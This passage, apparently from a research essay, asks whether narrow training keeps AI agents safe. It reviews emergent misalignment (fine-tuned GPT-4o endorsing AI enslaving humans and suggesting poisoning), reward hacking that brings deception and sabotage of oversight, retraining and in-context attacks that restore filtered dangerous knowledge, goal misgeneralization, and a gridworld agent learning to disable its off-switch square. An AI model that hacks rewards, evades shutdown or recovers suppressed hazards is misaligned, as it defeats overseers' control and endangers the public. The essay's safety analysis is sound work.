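| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The model trained on the smallest collection of environments performed best, and the one trained on the largest performed slightly worse than the untrained model. The collections also differ in other ways, including how well their makers checked them and how natural the requests sound, so this is not evidence that fewer environments are better. But a regulator who used the number of environments to rank the trained models by tool-use ability would get the order exactly backwards.

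The order in which environments are added can also affect transfer. Xi and colleagues trained one model in BabyAI and then SearchQA, and another in the reverse order. The first scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game and 10 points higher in the household environment, neither of which was in training. These differences are several times the average benefit that a single environment brought elsewhere. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better starting point.

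Measuring how different the environments are would be better than counting them, but the obvious measures don't work very well. Zhu and colleagues picked three sets of 30 environments, each intended to be as varied as possible. Training on the set picked by written descriptions improved results in held-out environments by 2.8% over the untrained model, compared with 19.5% for the set picked by program code and 40.3% for the set picked by the abilities that agents used. This last set covered all 72 core abilities found in the full 200 environments. A developer limited to 30 environments could therefore lose very little breadth.

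The ability measure could in principle serve the opposite purpose, by identifying environments that teach nothing beyond what a product needs. This would take a lot of work, because someone would have to collect attempts in each environment and have a model label them, and the labels would cover only the abilities that appeared in those attempts. Testing the finished agent in held-out environments is simpler and measures transfer directly, but only if the scores accurately reflect what the agent can do.

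### What a low score can hide

A low score in a new environment doesn't show that the agent lacks flexible goal-directed control, because an agent can choose a sensible action and still fail to express it in a form the environment accepts. ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" to every invalid command, so an agent that decides to open the fridge but words the command incorrectly gets the same reply as one that doesn't know what to do.

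Zhu and colleagues tested an untrained model on single-turn puzzles. It solved 13.5% when it had only the picture and 31.7% when they added a text description of the puzzle's current state. Its weights had not changed, so trouble reading the picture had hidden more than half of what it could do. Adding an explanation of the rules instead raised success from 13.5% to 19.8%, which suggests that some failures came from not knowing what the actions did.

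The form of the observations can determine whether training works. Liu and colleagues first presented Sokoban as a grid of symbols, and reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement. When they listed the coordinates of the walls, box and target instead, the same kind of model learned the game. Someone who saw only the first attempt might have concluded that the model couldn't learn such puzzles.

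Other failures look more like a loss of flexible control. Xi and colleagues sorted mistakes in WebShop by type and found that agents trained in other environments lost track of what they had seen or done in 21.9% of their failures, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in WebShop. One agent trained in the household environment kept issuing nearly identical searches and getting the same results. An agent with flexible control should notice that a search isn't working and try something else.

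An agent may score well because of a habit that works across many environments, so it also helps to look at what the agent does. During reinforcement learning, the computer-use agents of Wang and colleagues began to send several actions at once, which shortened their attempts by 33% to 45%. They grouped actions with predictable results, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, but not actions whose results they needed to check, such as those that depended on a reply from the network. This suggests that the agents had learned something about the consequences of their actions, though they might only have learned which sequences were safe to group.

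A better test of narrow training would check whether the agent fails at the task itself or only at using the interface. Researchers could give the BabyAI agent a list of valid actions in WebShop and see whether its score recovers. If it does, the agent could already shop and lacked only the list. A safety case based on its original score of 10.3 would then fail once someone wrote a short program to supply that list.

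## Can narrow later training restrain a model pretrained on broad data?

The Sokoban agents started from random weights, so they learned only what their one game taught them. The language models in the later experiments had all been pretrained on text that describes shops, kitchens, board games and nearly everything else. Narrow training comes too late to stop their general abilities from forming. It might weaken those abilities, leave them unchanged, or make them easier to use.

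### Practice in one subject, tests in others

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where they could run commands, edit files and install software. Strong models used it well without extra training. When one had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone, it installed Java and a program that turns chemical names into structures.

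Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did worse with the computer than without it. It solved 46.0% of mathematics problems by plain reasoning but 32.5% in the sandbox, where it averaged 23.7 turns per task and made little use of the tools. Cheng and colleagues then trained copies of it in the sandbox by reinforcement learning. One copy practised only mathematics, another only software engineering, and a third general reading tasks based on encyclopedias, fiction, news and exams, with the documents stored as files. The table gives their sandbox scores in percent.

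| Test | Before training | Mathematics only | Software only | General data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 60.0 | 47.8 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.6 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 38.7 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 12.8 |

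The model trained only on mathematics improved in all six other areas, by 5.6 points on average. The model trained on general reading tasks ended up slightly better at mathematics than the one trained on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues write that every kind of data generalized to some degree, but the software-trained model gained only 0.2 points on average outside software and got worse at physics and chemistry.

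Much of the improvement was in using abilities the model already had. Before this training, it answered 56.4% of the chemistry questions correctly without a computer. Mathematics practice raised its chemistry score in the sandbox from 49.3% to 60.0%, but about two thirds of that gain only brought it up to its original score without a computer. After training on the general data, the model needed 7.0 turns per task instead of 23.7 and used the computer's tools more often. It also checked its work more when it had no computer, using 37 self-checking phrases per answer instead of 20.

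Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) found transfer from narrower training in *GEM*, a collection of environments for training language-model agents. An agent that practised only easy Sudoku also improved on three other kinds of reasoning task. The researchers call these results encouraging but initial, and three kinds of task are too few to show how far the benefit extends.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with no way to look anything up. Its average score on six other question sets rose from 13.9% to 23.0%. HotpotQA can't have taught it many of the facts those sets ask about, so the model had probably become better at recalling what it learned in pretraining, or at giving answers in the expected form. Adding a second question set to the training raised the average across all seven sets by only about one more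 point.

### What changes between training and testing

These gains seem to conflict with the results of Xi and colleagues, whose models improved more than ten times as much in their training environment as elsewhere. But the experiments changed different things between training and testing. A test can require new knowledge, use a new interface (the commands an agent can give and how it sees the results), or change what each action does.

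| Training and test | Knowledge | Interface | Rules | Average gain in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then other subjects in the sandbox | new | same | same | 5.6 points |
| One question set, then six others | new | same | same | 9.1 points |
| Easy Sudoku, then other reasoning tasks | little needed | similar | new | some improvement |
| One of Xi and colleagues' environments, then the other four | partly new | new | new | about 3 points |

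A change of subject is a small obstacle for a pretrained model, because pretraining covered the other subjects too. The model has more trouble with a new interface, because it has to work out how to express what it already knows. This comparison is rough, since the models and tests differ. It also doesn't explain why the software-trained model gained almost nothing, even though it had the same kind of computer in every test. That model's score for finding information in long documents fell slightly, although practice with files of code could plausibly have helped.

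If this reading is right, the weak transfer that Xi and colleagues found comes mostly from unfamiliar commands and page formats. It would then be a poor safeguard for the same reason that the BabyAI agent's missing list of actions is.

### Narrow bad examples and broad bad conduct

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

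The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. But according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also praised the Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to 20% of a selected group of questions and 5.9% of a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this behavior emergent misalignment.

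Training on bad advice misaligns models even more than training on bad code. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and between 16.7% and 35.0% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates on questions outside the field of training: 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

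Vetter and colleagues also trained the same four models on good advice in the same fields, and no more than 0.42% of their answers were misaligned. The bad content therefore causes the misalignment, not narrowness alone, and the effects spread to other subjects even when the bad content covers only one.

### Why the bad conduct spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. If fine-tuning then rewards insecure code, the model could learn the specific rule "write insecure code, but behave well otherwise", or it could shift toward a malicious character who would write such code anyway. Both fit the training examples, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" both fit the mazes that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. The shift in character may need only a small adjustment, because the model can already imitate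 a malicious character.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature that became more active after the training normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter and colleagues found a similar feature in Google's Gemma 3. Strengthening it alone made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

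Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A grader returns only a score, which contains far less information than a written example. The scores are unlikely to have taught the model how a villain talks, but they could have made a character it had already learned more likely to appear. References to a "bad boy persona" or something similar appeared in the written reasoning of some of the trained models.

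*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides further evidence that the breadth comes from earlier training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly taught the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment.

The explanation is incomplete. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from this material reliably made models misaligned, but training on the documents themselves didn't. The form of the examples evidently matters as well as their subject.

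Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about agents than about chatbots. Most of these experiments scored single answers, not plans carried out over many steps, and the misaligned models still answered most questions normally. That looks more like an unstable character than a steady goal. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, using 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well.

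Agents are more likely to face another version of this problem, in which a flawed grader rewards cheating. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious by the usual test, but they did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often. Training a coding agent in one environment with a flawed grader could therefore make it less honest in others.

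### Removing a subject from a trained model

Because narrow later training doesn't reliably confine a broad model, developers could try to narrow the model itself. The cheapest method is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it performs badly on a chosen subject. Unlearning usually hides knowledge more than it removes it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which a few hundred steps of further training restored the suppressed knowledge at negligible expense.

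Unlearning can also have this side effect. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) links emergent misalignment to unlearning that targets a narrow subject. Trying to make a model safer in one area could therefore make it behave worse in others.

### Keeping a subject out of pretraining

Filtering removes a subject from the data before pretraining begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used for the last part of the data, had a small classifier check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

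They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the dangerous knowledge, and their general abilities showed no sign of damage. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that this attack could raise the filtered models' scores, but they stayed well below those of an unfiltered model.

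Training on 300 million tokens takes little computing for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain, since the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A much easier attack needs no training. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up a missing subject and use its general abilities to apply what it found.

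In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for models with about a billion parameters.

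| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering out individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression helped more in larger models. Its advantage over filtering grew from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at about a billion. It did some harm to performance in biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, but little to general ability. Even so, undoing the strongest method took only about 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining.

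Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different tests. A model can probably learn to predict medical papers fairly quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which a model is less likely to recover from a small sample of text.

### Skills that no single subject contains

Filtering may work less well against hacking than against dangerous biology, because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. A developer can delete instructions for attacks from the training data, but a model that is good at programming may still be able to devise the attacks. Facts about a particular virus, by contrast, appear in relatively few documents and are hard to deduce from anything else.

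O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. In earlier experiments by other teams, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour.

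Flexible goal-directed control is probably even harder to filter out than hacking. People make plans, meet obstacles and change course in novels, news reports, repair manuals and emails, so a filter that removed all of this would leave very little text. Filtering appeals to developers because it leaves general abilities intact, but this also suggests that it won't prevent planning. It fits the version of the proposal that Bengio and colleagues favour, in which a capable agent stays ignorant of dangerous subjects. It gives little support to the hope of Hubinger and colleagues that restricted training would keep a learned optimizer from forming at all.

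### Starting again with a smaller model

Distillation, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a way to make narrow agents, might remove more of a general model's abilities. The "student" model learns from the general model's answers but starts from fresh weights, so it has no old abilities to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues describe a trial by Lee and others in which students distilled on filtered data lacked the unwanted abilities and were hard to retrain. But the students had at most 500 million parameters, and the retraining attacks lasted at most 500 steps, a twentieth as long as those on the filtered models.

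The teacher can also pass on more than the developer intends. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Cloud and others showing that a model's behavioural traits can transfer through data that seems unrelated to them. A student trained only on a general model's shopping decisions might pick up some of its other tendencies, and the developer couldn't rule this out just by checking what the training data is about.

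The surest way to keep pretraining from supplying variety is to skip it and train a new model only on data from its intended job. This works for a game like Sokoban, although Guez and colleagues' best network needed a billion steps of practice. It would be much harder for a shopping agent, which would have to learn English from product pages and customers' instructions.

Protein language models show that the approach can work where the data is plentiful and unlike ordinary text. They learn from amino acid sequences, which contain no descriptions of people making plans. Their developers may still need to filter the data, because some proteins are dangerous. Evo 2's developers left certain viral genomes out of the training data for their model, which is similar but trained on genomes. Other researchers found that later training on those viral genomes could improve some of the abilities the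 omission was meant to limit.

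## Does narrow training make failures safer or more dangerous?

Even if developers carefully narrow an agent's training, someone may use the agent in a situation that the training left out. The agent may then lose its competence, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed judging an agent's competence and goals separately. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that trains only with red doors and then encounters blue doors and other red objects. Their example can illustrate all four combinations of competent or incompetent behavior with the right or wrong goal.

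| | Keeps the intended goal | Has a different goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays competent** | Goes straight to the blue door | Goes straight to a red object (goal misgeneralization) |
| **Loses competence** | Tries to reach the blue door but gets stuck | Tries to reach a red object but gets stuck |

Safety researchers worry most about an agent that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. If it is capable enough, it might hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik suggests that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused there instead. An agent that loses its competence outside the training environment can do less in pursuit of a wrong goal, which is probably the best argument that narrow training makes failures safer.

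In the comments, readers questioned whether competence and goals can be separated. For example, a robot that plans by searching may do badly in a new place only because the search is too hard. An observer who assumed it planned perfectly would infer a goal nobody had given it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) estimated the probability that an agent in a small grid world was pursuing a goal rather than following a fixed rule. They did this by comparing how likely the agent's path would be in each case. The probability was over 99.9% for a policy that went to where the goal used to be, and 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly elsewhere. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for video games they relied on well-chosen tests instead.

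### What red doors leave undecided

If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors scores the same as one that seeks red things, so training favours neither goal. Adding even a million more mazes of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two agents would still score the same.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which the reward matches exactly what the designers want, from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue more generally that many rules fit any finite set of examples and few of them are what the designers intended. Their example is an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and may fail when an insect appears somewhere else.

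Which goal an agent learns then depends on which features its network learns most easily, and this is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than colour for agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes.

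The agent can also learn to rely on someone else. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that always did so. The agent learned to follow the expert, which works only while the expert goes the right way.

### The coin at the end of the level

The founding experiment used CoinRun, the platform game in which agents need thousands of generated levels to become reliably competent. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, but during testing it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

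The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had varied widely in terrain, which made the agent competent, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

The team then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. Larger shares reduced the error further. Agents sometimes touch a coin by accident, so the team also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed it slightly less often than that, so they had not learned to ignore it completely.

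The agent might have learned to reach the end wall rather than to go right, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that predicts reward and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

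An agent can also mistake a means for the goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

### How many exceptions are enough?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the number of exceptions needed to fix the goal varies, so a few are not always enough, as they were in the 2% result. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. For example, a maze with a blue door and a red vase is distinguishing, unlike a maze with only a red door.

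Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose that every level is worth at most one point. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most α points on average. Real training stops some small amount ε short of the best possible score. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal can still count as fully trained. For instance, if 1% of mazes have blue doors, an agent that seeks red things averages at least 0.99, so a developer who accepts any average above 0.98 could accept it. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

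The team tested this with a simulated mouse in three maze games. They varied α from zero to 10% and included fully distinguishing levels for comparison.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
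| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried curricula that select levels where the agent has high regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that seeks red things has zero regret in a maze with a red door, but a regret of 1 in a maze with a blue door that it ignores. The curriculum therefore repeats the mazes with blue doors. If those mazes rise from 1% of practice to half of it, the average penalty for the wrong goal rises from 0.01 points per maze to 0.5.

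In theory, an agent trained to minimize its worst regret cannot misgeneralize in this way within the available levels. In experiments, all the regret-based methods corrected the goal in the cheese-in-the-corner game when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The most advanced method succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

That method found the best possible score for each level by using a program that solved it, but developers usually can't find the best possible score for real work. When the researchers estimated that score from the agent's own best attempt, the same curriculum did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done there. These methods also need a reliable reward in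 the unusual levels, and they can't repeat a kind of level that never comes up.

### Goals that outlast their training

When developers narrow only the last stage of training, an agent may keep goals from earlier stages. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairings.

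The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required this. In about 90% of pairs, a model that gave each object one score per agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first. Agents trained on more colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object.

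Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Suppose training raises the value of the goal object to 8 and divides any increase equally between the two features. An agent learns to find red crosses, and its developers then retrain it to find red rings.

| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
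| After retraining on red rings | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A red ring is now worth 8, as the developers intended. But if the agent has to choose between a black cross and a black ring, it prefers the cross, because the cross is worth 4 and the ring is worth 2. The agent already valued red, so retraining didn't need to add much value to rings. If its second goal had been a black ring, rings would have gained as much value as crosses.

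The full model allows for some features gaining value faster than others, as they do in real agents. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. They used one type of network in one kind of maze, so it is uncertain how well this applies to language models. Still, the result suggests that a narrow final stage can leave an agent with a mixture of old and new goals, even when the agent scores perfectly on the new task.

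### Running into the lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of a plain loss of competence. An agent has to cross a gap in a lake of lava to reach a goal. It gets 50 points for getting there and loses one for each step. The researchers trained two kinds of agent on a single layout for a million steps, then moved the gap by one square. The two kinds averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. Some agents ran into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

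These agents had learned something that worked in one layout but stopped working after a tiny change. None of them competently pursued a wrong goal, which advocates of narrow training might consider a success. But an agent that fails through incompetence can still do harm, for example if it runs into lava rather than a wall. A shopping agent that loses its competence might stop at an unfamiliar page, or it might place the same order a hundred times.

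*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such failures are harmful. Its environments were different layouts with the same rules. Agents had 50 steps to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares, one of which was lava. The researchers considered running out of time an acceptable failure and touching the lava a catastrophe. Agents that performed perfectly on their training layouts still often ended up in the lava on new ones. A standard agent did not reliably avoid the lava even after training on 1,000 layouts.

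In the grid, it helped to average the outputs of nine separately trained networks, and to add a classifier that blocked moves it classified as dangerous. In CoinRun, averaging five agents brought no significant improvement. An agent there may jump several steps before it lands in lava, and it can't change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford group that ran the experiments, also suspects that averaging made successive actions inconsistent. Disagreement between the networks helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, but it was less useful ten steps ahead, when a person would have had more time to intervene.

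Langosco and colleagues argue that a loss of competence risks only accidents, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. This seems right about the worst case. In a particular job, however, accidents could easily do more damage because they may be much more frequent. Developers who rely on incompetence as a safeguard therefore need to ensure that a confused agent does nothing irreversible.

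They also can't assume that a narrowly trained agent will be too incompetent to interfere with its own shutdown. In another small world, Leike and colleagues placed a square in the agent's path that stopped it half the time, and a button that disabled the square. One of the two kinds of agent learned to detour to the button because pressing it raised its average score. It could learn this without broad training because the off switch was part of its only environment.

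### Language models start out competent

A language model is already capable after pretraining, so narrow training afterwards may leave it with the wrong goal and the ability to pursue it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment much like the CoinRun one. Models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to pick an answer by its position, even though every reward in training went to a correct answer. Their behaviour also changed on kinds of questions they had never trained on, much as emergent misalignment spreads beyond the subject of training.

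Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted DeepMind's grid worlds into text. In the lava world, where a good score is about 40, four large models averaged between −55 and −7 without practice. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These all did badly at first, but after training, models of every size did well in the lava world.

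Training can improve a model's competence without correcting what it pursues. In one world, the designers want a boat to complete laps of a track but reward it for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 points of reward but scored close to zero on a hidden measure of progress around the track, on which completing laps would have scored about 50. This is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself was flawed.

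Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to the models' initial competence. The models found the back-and-forth trick so quickly that they never tried a full lap, and training can't reinforce something a model never tries. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't prevent a similar failure in another of the worlds.

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can benefit from having its goal stated in words. One large, untrained model scored −9 on the hidden measure when it had to work out the purpose of the boat race, and 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The prompt made the goal clearer without adding any environments, but the model still scored less than half of what it could have.

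Incompetence can also look like good behaviour. In the off-switch world, another large model scored almost perfectly on safety because it never tried to avoid being stopped. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. A model that understood the square might avoid it.

### Fixing the goal without widening the agent's reach

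The remedy for an ambiguous goal is more varied training, which the proposal would limit. An agent trained on blue doors, wooden doors and car doors is more likely to learn what a door is. But if it encounters them in offices, car parks and ships, it may also learn to navigate all of those places.

CoinRun suggests that developers can often avoid this conflict. Moving the coin changes neither the controls nor the physics, so the agent still trains in a single environment. It learns to reach more places within that game but gets no practice with shops or email. Developers can therefore use few environments and vary the features that an agent might confuse with the goal.

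Ruling out wrong rules may take surprisingly few mazes. Suppose 1,000 wrong rules fit the original training mazes, and the developers start to vary every feature of the mazes at random. If each wrong rule has an even chance of failing in any new maze, about 500 still fit after one maze and about one after ten. After 20 mazes, the chance that any survives is roughly one in a thousand. Real training needs many more examples, because one failure isn't enough to train a rule out of an agent, but the number of possible rules is not the main difficulty.

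The main difficulty is that developers can vary only the features they think of and can simulate. Small variations may also not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, then placed it randomly within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until it was quite large.

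Some goals lead to different behavior only outside the training environment. A shopping agent might learn to buy what the customer wants, or to place whatever order the store's grader scores highly. If the grader is accurate, the agent will behave the same way under either goal, whatever the store's products, prices or page layouts. The two goals might lead to different behavior only when the agent can reach the grader's files or works somewhere without a grader. To train on such cases, developers would have to give the agent experience with files or other workplaces, which would widen its competence.

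Even very broad training may not settle this question, because nearly every training environment has a grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a language model that appeared to reason about the grader or the reward in almost all environments during reinforcement learning. The goal "score well with the grader" is like "go right" in a game where every coin is on the right. Adding a thousand more environments with accurate graders wouldn't put that goal at a disadvantage.

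Some methods for fixing goals also improve competence. Researchers originally promoted the regret-based curricula as a way to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Training these agents to recognize impossible targets reduces both kinds of failure, because an agent must understand its own abilities to reject a bad target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that a method that improves only competence could make outcomes worse, since the agent would be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

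### Is a moderate amount of variety the worst?

If the variety of training environments affects both competence and goals, restricting it partially could be more dangerous than restricting it strictly or not at all. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Its last column is the chance that an agent stays competent in a new situation multiplied by the chance that a competent agent has the wrong goal.

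| Variety in training | Stays competent | Wrong goal, if competent | Competent with the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Moderate | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Great | 95% | 5% | 4.8% |

An agent trained with little variety usually has the wrong goal but can seldom pursue it effectively, while one trained with moderate variety has become competent before its goal is clear. Langosco and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization give this idea some support. Training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, and a goal other than the intended one must still fit the rewards.

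The experiments fit this pattern loosely. Agents trained on one lava layout lost their competence, agents trained on many CoinRun levels competently ran past the coin, and agents that had also trained with moved coins mostly went to get it. But the experiments used different games and agents, and none increased variety step by step from a single layout while measuring both competence and goals. CoinRun also shows that total variety is the wrong thing to measure, because thousands of levels with a fixed coin leave the goal ambiguous, while moving the coin in a small share of levels removes much of the ambiguity.

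For a pretrained model, the first row of the table may be unrealistic. If pretraining gives the model a 95% chance of staying competent, it competently pursues the wrong goal about 86% of the time when later training has little variety, more than at any other level of variety. Real models lose more competence than that in unfamiliar environments, though often only because of the interface. Narrow training is therefore most likely to make failures safer when an agent starts from random weights and more dangerous when it starts from a capable language model.

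## Can deployment be kept as narrow as training?

A narrowly trained agent may lose its competence or pursue the wrong goal when its situation changes. Developers who rely on narrow training also need to keep the deployed agent in situations like those it trained in. They can limit its actions, keep its inputs fixed, cap its time and resources, and withdraw it when conditions fall outside the range they approved. The table gives some invented examples.

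| What developers limit | Shopping agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and tools | It can search and click but can't send email | It can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal |
| Inputs | It receives page text in one fixed format | It accepts destinations only inside its service area |
| Time and resources | It has ten turns and 90 dollars | It drives only at certain hours |
| Conditions of use | It hands over to a person if the checkout page changes | It pulls over if thick fog sets in |

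These measures restrict what a system may do without changing what it has learned. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes why this distinction matters in policing. To build an older system for matching faces or predicting reoffending, developers needed labelled data, specialist engineers and an exact definition of a correct answer. That work gave them error rates to check and kept the number of systems small enough for auditors to keep up. A general-purpose language model needs only a new prompt to take on another task, so the model that drafts an officer's emails can also summarize witness statements.

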